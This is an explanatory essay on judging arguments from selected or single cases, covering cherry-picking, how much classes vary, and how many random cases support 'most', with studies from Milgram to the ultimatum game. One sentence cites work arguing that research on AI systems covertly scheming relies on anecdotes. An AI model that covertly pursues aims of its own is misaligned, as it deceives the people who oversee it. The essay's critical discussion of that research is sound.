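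The famous figure is still important. Twenty-five of forty ordinary people went on to 450 volts in one set-up, while psychiatrists who had read the plan expected about one in 800 to do so. Allowing for chance, this suggests that between half and three quarters of similar people would have gone on. Later work supports this, though researchers have had to change the procedure for ethical reasons. Uzelac and Yang describe a 2009 replication by Jerry Burger, which he stopped once the teacher had passed 150 volts. In his study 70% were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable condition, and chance could explain the difference. In a 2015 Polish study with a similar procedure, 90% complied fully.

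Many of the teachers seem to have suspected that the shocks were not real, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often pressed them harder than his script allowed. At most, the figure supports the claim that most people like these would go on when a scientist stands over them and insists, not that most people will hurt a stranger whenever somebody tells them to.

### Fast-growing countries and quiet trade unions

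Milgram's critics had his data sheets, but in most fields someone first has to collect the missing cases. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, a few developing countries grew much faster than the rest, and scholars tried to explain why. They most often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government tightly controlled workers and their unions during the years of fastest growth. Several scholars concluded that controlling labour helps a country grow, for instance by attracting foreign investors.

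Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objects that the scholars knew what the fast growers had in common but had not checked whether slow growers lacked it. Any five countries have many things in common. Suppose a scholar considers fifty traits, each present in half of all developing countries and unrelated to growth. The chance that all five fast growers share a given trait is 1 in 32, so we should expect them to share one or two of the fifty by luck.

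Geddes, an American political scientist, then collected the other cases. She scored each country from 1 to 4 for how severely it restricted labour, using US State Department human rights reports, and took figures for growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982 from the World Bank. She left out countries with Communist governments, very small countries, rich oil exporters and countries in civil war for much of the period. The table gives r², the share of the differences in growth that a straight-line relationship with labour repression accounts for.

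| Countries compared | r² |
|---|---|
| Seven in East Asia | 0.56 |
| Developing countries in general | 0.07 |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 0.01 |

A specialist on East Asia would have seen a strong relationship between repression and growth, but it disappears in the wider sets of countries. Choosing East Asia comes close to choosing countries for their growth, even if the scholar picked the region for other reasons. Income per head there grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory. She accepted that a test with only two variables could miss a real effect, and that among the more advanced countries moderate repression might help growth while severe repression did not.

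Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agree that choosing extreme cases is a serious problem but doubt that it explains Geddes's results. Choosing only high-growth countries should normally make a relationship look weaker. In their constructed example, the line relating a cause to its effect has a slope of 0.77 across all cases but only 0.18 among those with the strongest effects. Cases with little of the cause get into the second group only if something else has raised their outcomes, and this hides the cause's influence. Geddes found the opposite, a relationship that was strong among fast growers and absent elsewhere.

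Collier and Mahoney suspect the difference comes from which countries she compared and how she scored them. Some scholars had applied the claim to any country industrialising for export, however poor. Geddes's set of more advanced countries appears to leave out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, which were in her East Asian set. Without those three, the strong East Asian relationship would depend on a single country. Collier and Mahoney also reinterpret Chile and Argentina, which she had counted as repressive and slow-growing. In their view, powerful labour movements had first helped to cause economic crises in both countries, and the slow growth was a result of those crises. With the three Asian countries added, and Chile, Argentina and Uruguay scored differently, they expect a substantial positive relationship. They call the overall result ambiguous.

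Collier and Mahoney's point about the missing countries is strong, because Geddes has to test the claim on the countries it was meant to cover. Their point about scoring is weaker, because they reconsidered countries that spoil the relationship, and a scholar who looks for reasons to reclassify only the awkward cases will usually find some. They would need to check whether crisis or repression came first in every country, including South Korea and Singapore. Even if they are right, the original five countries were poor evidence, since nobody can learn from five successes whether failures had the same trait.

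Critics can easily choose unsuitable cases too, as another of Geddes's examples shows. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military pressure from abroad. Geddes found eight heavy military defeats in Latin America, of which only one, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within twenty years. But Collier and Mahoney point out that Skocpol had limited her argument to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, so it didn't cover any of these countries.

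Geddes also criticised the economist Albert Hirschman, whose study of inflation in Chile ended in 1961, after two unusually calm years. She quoted him as predicting that the groups driving up prices by competing for income would come to see that this was futile. Inflation soon rose again. Her paper was about the dangers of selection, but according to Collier and Mahoney, her quotation left out contrary evidence, a sentence in which Hirschman allowed that the opposite might happen and "nothing is resolved".

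### A chimpanzee's best phrase

Sometimes a striking case and the record to check it against come from the same animal. In the 1960s and 1970s, several American researchers taught chimpanzees signs from American Sign Language. The best-known phrase came from Washoe, who saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Some people took this as proof that she had invented a name for it. She may have, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird on it.

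The phrase is less impressive if we consider how many others she might have produced. If a chimpanzee knew a hundred signs and made 19,000 two-sign combinations at random, each of the 10,000 possible ordered pairs would turn up about twice on average. Observers would forget most of them and remember the few that happened to suit the occasion. Chimpanzees don't pick signs at random, but an apt pair still proves little unless we know how many inapt ones there were.

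In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace, Petitto and colleagues used such a record of a young chimpanzee called Nim. They analysed more than 19,000 of his multi-sign utterances, and the results at first seemed to be evidence of language. Certain signs, such as "more", tended to come in a particular position, and neither memorised phrases nor a habit of putting signs in certain positions could explain this. But videotapes showed that most of Nim's utterances followed a prompt from his teacher, and that he interrupted far more often than a child interrupts an adult.

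Terrace and colleagues needed more than a full count of Nim's phrases, because the evidence that changed their conclusion was what his teachers had signed just before he did. They also found similar patterns in films of other apes. The researchers who made those films probably chose scenes that showed their animals at their best, which would make the finding stronger evidence than the same patterns in a random sample. *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, a later article by Terrace, goes further and concludes that chimpanzees cannot learn even words. Nim's record alone could not establish that claim about a whole species.

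In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue that some research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue aims of their own, relies on striking anecdotes, as the ape studies did.

### Whether people allow for selection

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) found in *Selective sampling and inductive inference* that people can take selection rules into account, although readers of Hamill's welfare story had judged other recipients by a woman they were told was atypical. In four experiments, participants saw identical samples but heard different accounts of how the researchers had chosen them.

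In the first experiment, 100 students imagined that they were scientists on an unexplored island. Everyone saw twenty small birds, all of which had a substance called plaxium in their blood. One group learned that the expedition had only had time to test small birds. The other learned that the expedition had kept only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The students then estimated how many sparrows, owls, mice and other animals on the island would have plaxium.

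The right answer depends on the rule. If the expedition tested only small birds, we learn nothing about owls and mice from their absence from the sample. If it kept any animal with plaxium, some owls or mice should have turned up if they had it, so their absence suggests that they don't. The second group did extend the property less widely than the first. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the birds with rocks on a distant planet, telling one group that a robot's claw could pick up only small rocks and the other that its camera photographed only rocks containing plaxium. The groups gave similar answers when the sample had two rocks, but clearly different ones when it had six or twelve. This is sensible, since two small rocks in a row might be luck.

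Participants were less good at combining the rule with a base rate. If large rocks are very rare, the camera might have missed them even if they contain plaxium, so their absence is weaker evidence that they don't. Participants did not take this into account in the third experiment, which had 789 people, and three similar studies found the same. They did in the fourth experiment, after Hayes and colleagues raised the ratio of common to rare rocks from about 6:1 to 25:1 and showed it in two columns on the screen.

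The participants noticed that other kinds of animal were missing but gave less thought to missing small birds without plaxium, and this weakness matters more for cherry-picking. An expedition that keeps only animals with plaxium will never bring back a small bird without it, so the twenty birds can't show what share of small birds have plaxium, just as the clinic's sixty success stories could not show how many patients recovered. Hayes and colleagues compared the participants with a mathematical model that allowed for these missing birds, and the participants seemed to give them less weight than the model did, most clearly in the first experiment.

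The researchers also told participants the selection rule, which listeners seldom learn, and in the last three experiments nobody could begin until they had answered questions about it correctly. Hayes and colleagues accept that, outside the laboratory, people may not understand the selection or even know that there has been any. Their example is managers who study their current staff to learn what makes a good employee, and forget about the applicants they turned away. The main problem for most listeners may therefore be that nobody tells them the selection rule, rather than that they cannot allow for it, so asking for it is a useful habit.

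### Signs of cherry-picking

A listener who cannot find out the selection rule can still look for signs that the cases were cherry-picked. The simplest sign is that the speaker never says how they found the cases. A speaker gives a rule by saying "I wrote down every accident I passed last year" or "I looked up the first twenty in the county records", but not by saying "Take the crash on the ring road". The choice of rule matters in research too. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated several rules for choosing cases to compare and found that some led to correct conclusions about causes much more reliably than others. A stated rule is most convincing if the speaker settled on it before seeing the results, since anyone can later come up with a rule that fits the cases already picked.

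Another sign is a missing denominator. A listener told that "six crowds looted" needs to know whether it was six out of seven or six out of seven hundred. The scholars who studied fast-growing countries could say that five out of five controlled labour, but all five were successes. They had no figure for how many developing countries controlled labour, or how many of those grew. It is easy to mistake the share of fast-growing countries that controlled labour for the share of countries controlling labour that grew.

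The third sign is that an opposite case is easy to find. If a listener spends five minutes looking where the speaker looked and finds a crowd that helped an injured driver, the speaker probably came across one too. One opposite case doesn't disprove "most strangers loot", but it makes a one-sided list suspicious. If looting happened at 60% of accidents, ten accidents chosen at random would all involve looting only about six times in a thousand. Someone who presents ten cases of looting and no exceptions has almost certainly filtered them, even if the claim is true, unless looting is much more common than the claim implies.

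These signs are reasons to treat the case as one that somebody picked from many, and so to give it a likelihood ratio nearer to 2.5 or 1.08 than to 12. They don't prove dishonesty, because people rarely explain in conversation how they chose an example, and contrary cases may have left no records (survivorship bias). They also don't show that the conclusion is wrong.

### Open advocates

A defence lawyer's one-sided case is not a fallacy, partly because the prosecutor will present the rest of the evidence and partly because the jury knows which side the lawyer is on and can allow for it. Yudkowsky thinks that hearing two committed advocates is almost as good as hearing one curious investigator when the question has exactly two answers. He doubts that it works as well for questions with many sides, because an answer that suits neither advocate may never come up. For example, "Are people selfish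 or kind?" has more than two answers if it depends on how many people are present and whether there is whisky on the road.

A speaker commits the fallacy by presenting cases chosen to support one side as though they were a balanced survey. The clinic manager's leaflet would be an ordinary advertisement if it were headed "Some of our happy patients". Scott Ritter told his readers that he was leaving things out, so they could at least allow for the omissions.

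Listeners can also misuse the idea of selection by dismissing any evidence they dislike as filtered. Yudkowsky warns against this, since every speaker selects something. The warning applies especially to people who have already taken a side. They probably know their own best arguments, so they learn nothing new when an opponent leaves those out, but the facts the opponent does mention are still evidence. A guest who has spent years collecting stories of helpful strangers has to count the whisky crash alongside them, even though the man chose it.

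## Judging how much the members of the class differ

Suppose the man at dinner did not pick his story, because the whisky crash is the only accident he has ever come upon. His listeners still have to decide how much they can learn from one case about other accidents.

In *A System of Logic*, Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough to establish a general law, while countless instances without a known exception sometimes do little to establish one. He thought even the wisest of the ancients could not have answered this. When a chemist reports the properties of a new substance after one careful experiment, people expect every other sample to behave the same way. But however many black crows people have seen, Mill thought they should still believe one reliable witness who reports having examined a grey one in an unexplored region.

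Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, argue that advances in statistics largely explain when a single case can support a generalisation. It depends on how much the members of the class differ in the property at issue. Samples of an element hardly differ in whether they conduct electricity, but animals of one species may differ in colour. A single case cannot show how much the members differ, because it takes at least two cases to see a difference.

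Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance of looting at any given accident, then hears of one fairly chosen accident at which strangers looted. Her new estimate for the next accident should depend on what she already knew about how accidents vary.

| What she knew beforehand | Chance of looting at the next accident |
|---|---|
| Strangers loot at every accident or at none | 100% |
| The share of accidents with looting could be anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 67% |
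| The share is somewhere between 40% and 60%, all equally likely | 51% |

Each row's figure is the average of the squared share divided by the average share, which in the middle row is ⅓ ÷ ½. In the first row the members of the class are all alike, so one crash settles the question. In the last row she already knows that accidents vary, so the crash barely changes what she should expect.

### Floridium and the Barratos

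Nisbett and colleagues tested whether people with little statistical training reason this way. They asked 46 students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island and finding a bird called the shreeble, a people called the Barratos and a very rare element called floridium. Some students read about one example of each, others about three or 20, and all the examples in a sample had the same property. The students then estimated what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or samples of floridium on the island had that property, and gave their reasons.

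| Property | Students who called the class uniform | Their average estimate | Students who called it varied | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Floridium burns with a green flame | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Barratos are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
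| Barratos are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

(The remaining students gave reasons that appealed to neither.)

Students most often answered 100% for both properties of floridium and for the islanders' skin colour, even from a single example. They were less confident about the other three properties after 20 examples than about these three after one. A larger sample clearly raised their estimates only for obesity. Ten students complained that a sample was too small, nine of them about properties that most students thought varied.

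The students distrusted small samples when judging obesity but accepted them when judging skin colour, although both questions concerned the same islanders. A class can be uniform in one property and varied in another, so asking whether "people" are a uniform class is too vague.

The experiment is small, with only about fifteen students for each sample size. It shows that people use their beliefs about uniformity, but not that those beliefs are correct. An explorer who first met a visitor from elsewhere could be confident about the skin colour of the Barratos and still be wrong.

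People are particularly likely to be wrong about groups they don't belong to. In 1980 the psychologists George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers universities videotapes of a young man making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. The students then estimated how many of 100 participants had made the same choice. They generalised more from the man's choice when they believed he came from the other university. Quattrone and Jones argued that people know how varied their own group is, but feel free to assume that members of other groups are much alike.

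Nisbett and colleagues repeated this with 115 University of Michigan students, using tapes of people described as students at Michigan or Ohio State. They found a gap of similar size, though it could have been chance. They also asked some participants to list the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question before watching the tapes. Those participants generalised more, and most of the increase came from students judging their own university, which the questions had made look more uniform to them.

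This may help explain why so many readers accepted Turnbull's account of the Ik. Few people in London would have drawn conclusions about all Londoners from two years spent in one street during a famine.

### The fact that licenses the inference

The students relied on something they already knew about elements. Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that all reasoning from cases rests on such knowledge. He compares inferring that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on a few measurements. The second is weak because "wax" names many different mixtures.

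Norton argues that limiting the general rule to uniform classes doesn't save it. Nobody can say what "uniform" means in general, without mentioning particular facts about things like bismuth and wax, except by defining it as whatever makes the rule work. He concludes that there is no universal rule. The step from some bismuth to all bismuth is justified by a fact about chemistry, that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, though not necessarily the same shape. Even this fact has exceptions, since sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points. In the soup example, the fact that justified the generalisation was that somebody had stirred the pot.

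Someone judging an argument can check a fact, such as whether anybody stirred the soup, whereas the question of whether one case is enough has no general answer. The listener's confidence in that fact also limits her confidence in the conclusion. Suppose she is 90% sure that accidents are uniform, so that strangers either always loot or never do, and thinks these equally likely. If accidents are not uniform, she believes that strangers loot at half of them. After hearing of one looting, she should put the chance of looting at the next accident at 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%, or 95%. She should still be only 90% sure that accidents are uniform, because one looting was equally likely whether or not they are. A second looting would raise that to about 95%, and one helpful crowd would reduce it to zero.

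In *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2010) agrees with Norton about bismuth and wax but asks how anyone came to know that elements are uniform. Presumably they learned it by earlier inductions, and on Norton's theory each of those needed its own licensing fact. Just before people made their first induction, they knew only what they had observed and what followed from it by deduction. Kelly doubts that any of this could have licensed an inference beyond that knowledge.

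Norton had answered a version of this objection in 2003. He argued that scientists ordinarily justify facts by appealing to other facts, and that nobody had shown that this chain of justification must fail. His later book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, adds that investigators can start with a provisional guess, use it to justify an inference, and then look for independent evidence that the guess was right. The facts of a mature science support one another, so they need not all rest on a foundational set.

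This is a believable description of how sciences grow, though a sceptic could still ask why the first guess deserved any trust. Nobody has to settle that to judge a story about a lorry, because Norton and Kelly agree that background knowledge matters whenever people have it. Kelly's objection is still a useful warning, because the licensing fact is usually a generalisation from cases and may have been a hasty one. Arguments about human nature, for example, often assume without saying so that people are much the same everywhere.

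### What one patient could teach

That assumption is a good one for some human traits. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. The tissue included much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain. Afterwards Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events. He forgot people soon after they left the room, but his intelligence was unharmed. The psychologist Brenda Milner taught him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had tried it before.

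The case of H.M. proved that a person can lose the ability to form new memories of events while keeping his intelligence and the ability to learn a skill. One sound case was enough, because the claim is only about what is possible. Neuroscientists also concluded that other people need the same part of the brain to form such memories. That conclusion depends on human brains being built to much the same plan, which anatomists had established from many other people. It also never rested on H.M. alone, because Scoville and Milner's 1957 paper on him described eight other patients who had had tissue removed from both sides of the brain. Memory had suffered when the operation reached far enough back to damage the hippocampus, but not when it stopped short.

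People who worked with H.M., who had amnesia, described him as friendly and patient. Nobody concluded that people with amnesia are good-tempered, because people know that temper varies from person to person. His amnesia could be evidence about other people but his temper could not, just as a lump of bismuth can represent all bismuth in its melting point but not in its shape.

Even brain anatomy varies in some ways. The left side of the brain controls speech in most people, but not in a substantial minority of left-handed people. A doctor who generalised about speech from one left-handed patient might therefore be wrong about nearly everyone.

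### The ultimatum game in fifteen societies

Generosity towards strangers varies much more than the layout of the brain. Economists study it with the *ultimatum game*. One player receives a sum of money and offers a share to a second player, who doesn't know who the first is. They split the money as proposed if the second player accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

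Students in industrial countries play differently, usually offering between 40% and 50% and often refusing offers below 20%. By the mid-1990s economists had obtained similar results in enough cities to suspect that the pattern held for people in general.

The American anthropologist Joseph Henrich then ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. Their average offer was 26%, the most common was 15%, and the second player almost never refused. Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists later extended the study to 15 small-scale societies and published the results in 2001. Average offers ranged from the Machiguenga's 26% to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people offered more than half, and some second players refused these offers. The researchers thought they refused because accepting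 a large gift there puts a person under an obligation.

The two extreme groups each had only about twenty pairs of players, but luck would rarely produce a gap of 32 percentage points between groups of that size. Differences in how the researchers explained the game might account for part of the gap. Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more and where they cooperated more outside the family, as a Lamalera whaling crew must. Age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what individuals offered.

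A researcher who had run the game only in Lamalera could have concluded that people give away more than half, and one who had run it only with the Machiguenga could have concluded that they give away a quarter. A bigger sample from either place would have made the researcher more certain without making the conclusion any more accurate for other societies. None of the 15 societies played as purely selfish players would, so the variation is consistent with the claim that people everywhere care about more than their own money in this game, but not with the claim that people everywhere offer about 45%.

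### The people psychologists study

In 2010 Henrich and two fellow psychologists, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, argued that most psychology research had drawn its participants from an unrepresentative part of humanity. They called these participants WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. A survey of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 had found that 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which held about 12% of the world's population, and that 68% came from the United States alone. A large share were undergraduates. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan compared findings across populations and concluded that Western participants were often at the extreme end of the range, which would make them among the worst people to generalise from.

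An unusual sample is harmless if the property hardly varies, as the case of H.M. showed. Psychologists tended to assume that basic perception hardly varies, so Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan took their leading example of variation from perception. In the *Müller-Lyer illusion*, a line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equal line whose fins splay outwards. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested nearly 1,900 people in 16 groups around the world. Americans from Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion, while the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, hardly seemed to see it. Segall argued that people who grow up among square rooms and boxes learn to see such fins as the corners of things near or far away. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product".

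*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) argues that this is almost certainly false. Guppies, pigeons and horses behave as if they see the illusion, and people blind from birth feel it when they touch raised lines. The most direct evidence comes from nine Indian children, aged 8 to 16, who were born with dense cataracts. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, and researchers tested the children two days later, shortly after the patch came off. All nine saw the illusion in every version they were shown.

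Amir and Firestone also went back to Segall's reports. Only two of the non-Western groups, the Zulu and the San, lived mainly in round houses, and the Zulu saw a slightly stronger illusion than average. Labourers at a gold mine near Johannesburg, who worked among rails and props, saw one of the weakest illusions. Segall's team had discarded the answers of many participants they thought confused or biased, including more than half the participants in some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu come closer to the Western groups. One of the people giving the test admitted to an urge to correct respondents who gave the unexpected answer. Decades earlier, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had found a stronger illusion among forest-dwelling people in southern India than among the English.

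Henrich and colleagues had already objected in 2022 that the study of the Indian children was tiny, used a crude measure and did not establish how much the children had seen before. Amir and Firestone answer that nine children are plenty for the claim at issue. If all nine had been guessing, they would all have given the expected answer about once in 512 tries, even with only one question each. Amir and Firestone are right, because the claim that people need years among square corners to see the illusion is universal, and a few clear exceptions refute it. Sample size matters more for judging how strongly people in different places see the illusion. The children's answers can't settle that, since the children only chose which line looked longer.

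Researchers still disagree about that second question. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages, using several illusions that had not been tested across cultures before. It found "profound differences" in how the groups saw them, for example in the café wall illusion, where parallel lines look tilted. It concludes, against Amir and Firestone, that culture shapes perception in important ways. Both views could be right if the Müller-Lyer illusion needs no particular upbringing but upbringing changes how other figures look or how strong an illusion is. Some differences in upbringing may not matter. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes a study that showed 22 illusions to adults of similar social standing and found no evidence that being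 able to read changed what they saw.

The dispute does not justify the old habit of generalising from undergraduates, and Amir and Firestone themselves find the broader complaint about psychology's samples mostly convincing. But it shows that "people vary" is also a generalisation and needs the same checks as any other. Amir and Firestone mention a large study by Cao and colleagues (2022), which repeated 12 tasks on which earlier researchers had reported differences between Americans and Chinese. Most of the differences did not appear, and two went in the opposite direction. People who argue that humans differ everywhere can cherry-pick as easily as people who argue that humans are the same, by choosing the most exotic result.

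### Estimating variation before trusting a case

Anyone judging an argument from a single case should first identify the exact property being generalised, because a class can be uniform in one property and varied in another, as the Barratos and H.M. examples show. "Strangers took the bottles" could suggest at least two generalisations, one that people notice free whisky and one that they put it before an injured man. Motorists who drink are probably close to uniform in the first respect. The man at dinner wants the second generalisation, but nobody has a fact like the chemistry of bismuth to justify drawing it from one case.

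The next step is to look for existing evidence of variation. Researchers have often studied the same behaviour under different conditions, even if not in the same setting. In Milgram's obedience experiment, the share of participants who obeyed ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the version. In Darley and Latané's experiment, students who heard an apparent seizure were far more likely to go for help before it ended if they thought nobody else could hear it. Given how much people's treatment of strangers in trouble varied in these studies, there is little reason to suppose that one crowd can represent the rest.

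If there is no research, the judge can use her own experience, and two cases that turned out differently are enough to show that the class is not uniform. She should choose cases that differ in place, time and people, because similar cases can agree while the class as a whole varies. One of Nisbett's team long believed that reports of rain in England were exaggerated, because he had once spent ten days in London and it had drizzled only twice. People also vary from one day to the next. Nisbett and colleagues point out that sports fans accept that any team can beat any other on a given Sunday, but nobody says the same about parishioners' generosity. A judge considering one person's kindness or cruelty should ask what that person did the week before.

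An average can hide how much the members of a class differ. In a 1981 experiment by Silka that Nisbett and colleagues describe, some people tried to remember the average of a set of mental-health scores and others tried to remember the range. A week later, those who had remembered the average were more likely to take a new score as a sign of real change. Someone told that the average offer in a game was 40% should therefore ask for the lowest and highest offers, and how much the averages differed between places. The 17 societies with which Townsend compared the Ik differed so much that their average was a poor guide to the next society.

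She can also test her own assumptions. If a story about one villager in a distant country persuades her about the whole country, she can ask whether the same story about one of her neighbours would persuade her about the whole street. If it would not, she is probably treating the distant group as uniform because she knows so little about it. When a case concerns people like her, she can ask whether she would generalise from it if it concerned a distant group, since she may be exaggerating how much people like her differ from one another.

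When she can't find out how much the class varies, she should start by assuming that it varies a good deal if the property is something people choose to do, and less if it is part of how their bodies work. But it can be hard to tell which kind of property a trait is, as the Müller-Lyer dispute shows, and a single well-documented exception should change her mind in either case. A guest at the dinner who remembers one accident at which strangers stopped to help knows that crowds differ, so he can't use the whisky crash to predict what the next crowd will do.

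## Collecting the other cases and counting them

Once a listener knows that crowds differ, she can learn how often they loot only by looking at more crowds and counting those that looted. How reliable her count is depends on how she found the crowds.

### Settling the rules before looking

She should start by writing down what counts as a case. She might choose "accidents on public roads in this county last year in which somebody was hurt and at least one stranger arrived before the ambulance". That is narrower than "people in trouble", so her count will not be direct evidence about drownings or muggings. She must also be able to apply the definition without knowing how the strangers behaved. "Accidents that showed people's true colours" would fail this test, because she would be choosing accidents by what the strangers did.

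Next she needs a list of cases that wasn't compiled to make a point. The police log is better than a newspaper archive, since editors are more likely to print a story about looted whisky than one about a lent blanket. If the log has 300 accidents that fit, she can read them all, or number them and let a computer pick forty at random. A random sample of forty would be almost as precise if the log had 300,000, because precision depends mainly on the size of the sample.

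She also has to decide in advance how to code the outcomes. If one motorist phones for an ambulance while six others loot, the accident could count as help, as looting or as both. A second person who doesn't know what she expects to find should code some of the same files, so that she can see how often the two of them disagree.

Finally, she reports everything, including the exceptions, the accidents she dropped and the ones whose outcome she could not discover. Suppose strangers helped at 27 of her 40 accidents and did not help at 3, and the log does not record what happened at the other 10. She then knows only that strangers helped at between 27 and 37 of the 40, or 68% to 93%. Reporting 27 out of 30, or 90%, would assume that strangers helped just as often at the 10 unrecorded accidents.

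### How many cases "most" needs

Let p be the true share of accidents at which strangers help. If the cases are random and independent, meaning that each was equally likely to enter the sample and none influenced another, the chance that all n cases involve help is pⁿ, or n copies of p multiplied together. A long run of cases that all involve help is improbable if p is low, so a listener who sees one can rule out low values of p.

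By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The lowest value left satisfies pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n). They call this the one-sided 95% lower bound because the method sets the bound above the true share at most 5% of the time.

| Cases, all agreeing | Lowest true share not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
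| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One random accident with looting rules out only the idea that looting happens at fewer than 5% of accidents. Showing that it happens at most accidents takes at least five random cases, all with looting. If looting happened at only half of accidents, four random cases would all have it 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time, which is above the 5% cutoff. Five would all have it 1 time in 32, or about 3%.

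Each exception raises the number of cases needed to support a claim about most cases. With one exception, seven cases out of eight must fit the claim. With two exceptions it is nine out of eleven, and with three, ten out of thirteen. The man at dinner has come upon ten accidents, and strangers helped at nine of them. If those ten were a random draw, the lower bound on the share of accidents at which strangers help would be about 61%, and he could have told his fellow guests, with decent evidence, that most crowds help.

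These numbers hold only if the collector fixes the sample size beforehand. Suppose strangers help at exactly half of all accidents. A collector who checks after five, eight, eleven and thirteen cases, and stops as soon as she has enough to say that strangers help at most accidents, will reach that false conclusion about 8% of the time. Each check is valid on its own, but making four of them gives her more chances to be misled by luck.

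It takes many more cases to support "nearly all" than "most", as the 59 in the last row show. A sample can't establish "all" unless it includes the whole class or we already know that the class is uniform.

The *rule of three* is a quick version of the same sum. If n random cases include no exceptions, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. For 30 cases the rule gives 10%, against an exact figure of 9.5%. For ten cases it gives 30% against 26%, so its estimate is slightly too high for small samples.

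The rule is useful for judging claims of safety. If 300 patients take a new drug and nobody's liver fails, the true rate of liver failure could still be as high as one in a hundred. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 patients with no liver failure. That is one reason doctors' letters about single patients remain valuable after a drug has passed its trials.

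### Laplace's rule and its assumption

A person can use the lower bound to rule out some shares, but not to work out how likely the next case is to have the property. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for that in the eighteenth century. If s cases out of n have had the property, the probability that the next one has it is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This gives two thirds after a single case that had it, and eleven twelfths after ten out of ten.

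After one looted lorry, Laplace's rule gives a 67% probability of looting at the next accident. The rule assumes that the listener began by thinking every share of accidents with looting, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. On the same assumption, one looting makes it 75% probable that looting happens at most accidents. But the assumption also means that she gave looting an even chance at any accident before she heard the story, and few drivers would think it that likely. If the rule were applied after one golfer was struck by lightning, it would give the next golfer a two in three chance of being struck.

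Laplace knew that his rule was for people with no other information. He calculated that if the sun had risen every day for five thousand years, the odds on its rising tomorrow were 1,826,214 to one. He added that anybody who understood the astronomy should be far more confident. Listeners to the whisky story don't know the true share of looting, but they know something about roads and people, and should start from that.

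### When twelve people are one case

Suppose the twelve guards in a mock prison all turn harsh. With n = 12, the formula for unanimous cases gives a lower bound of 78%, but this doesn't show that at least three quarters of people would behave like this, because the guards aren't independent. They watch one another, answer to the same warden and have heard the same briefing. In the Stanford prison experiment, the warden took a reluctant guard aside and urged him to be tougher. If something about the prison made one guard harsh, it probably affected the others too.

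Statisticians measure this likeness by a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if guards in one prison resemble each other no more than guards from different prisons do, and 1 if everyone in a prison behaves identically. Averaging over more people cancels out their individual quirks but not the influences they share, so an average over n people from one group is only as reliable as an average over n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people.

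Twelve guards with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 12/(1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent guards. The lower bound falls from 78% to roughly 20%. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the twelve to 5.7.

Studying more guards in the same prison barely helps. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand guards in one prison provide no more information than two independent ones. Studying one guard in each of ten prisons would give better evidence. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation from a single prison. Measuring it requires comparing several prisons to see whether guards resemble their colleagues more than they resemble guards elsewhere.

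The same applies to the motorists on the ring road. Perhaps thirty people filled their car boots from the lorry, but each saw the others doing it, and most might have driven past if no one else had been looting it. A guest who counts thirty selfish strangers therefore has little more than one case, because they all come from the same crash.

### Street conflicts on camera

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) counted how often somebody steps in when people quarrel or fight in public. They treated each conflict as one case, however many people stood around it, which avoided the problem of the twelve guards.

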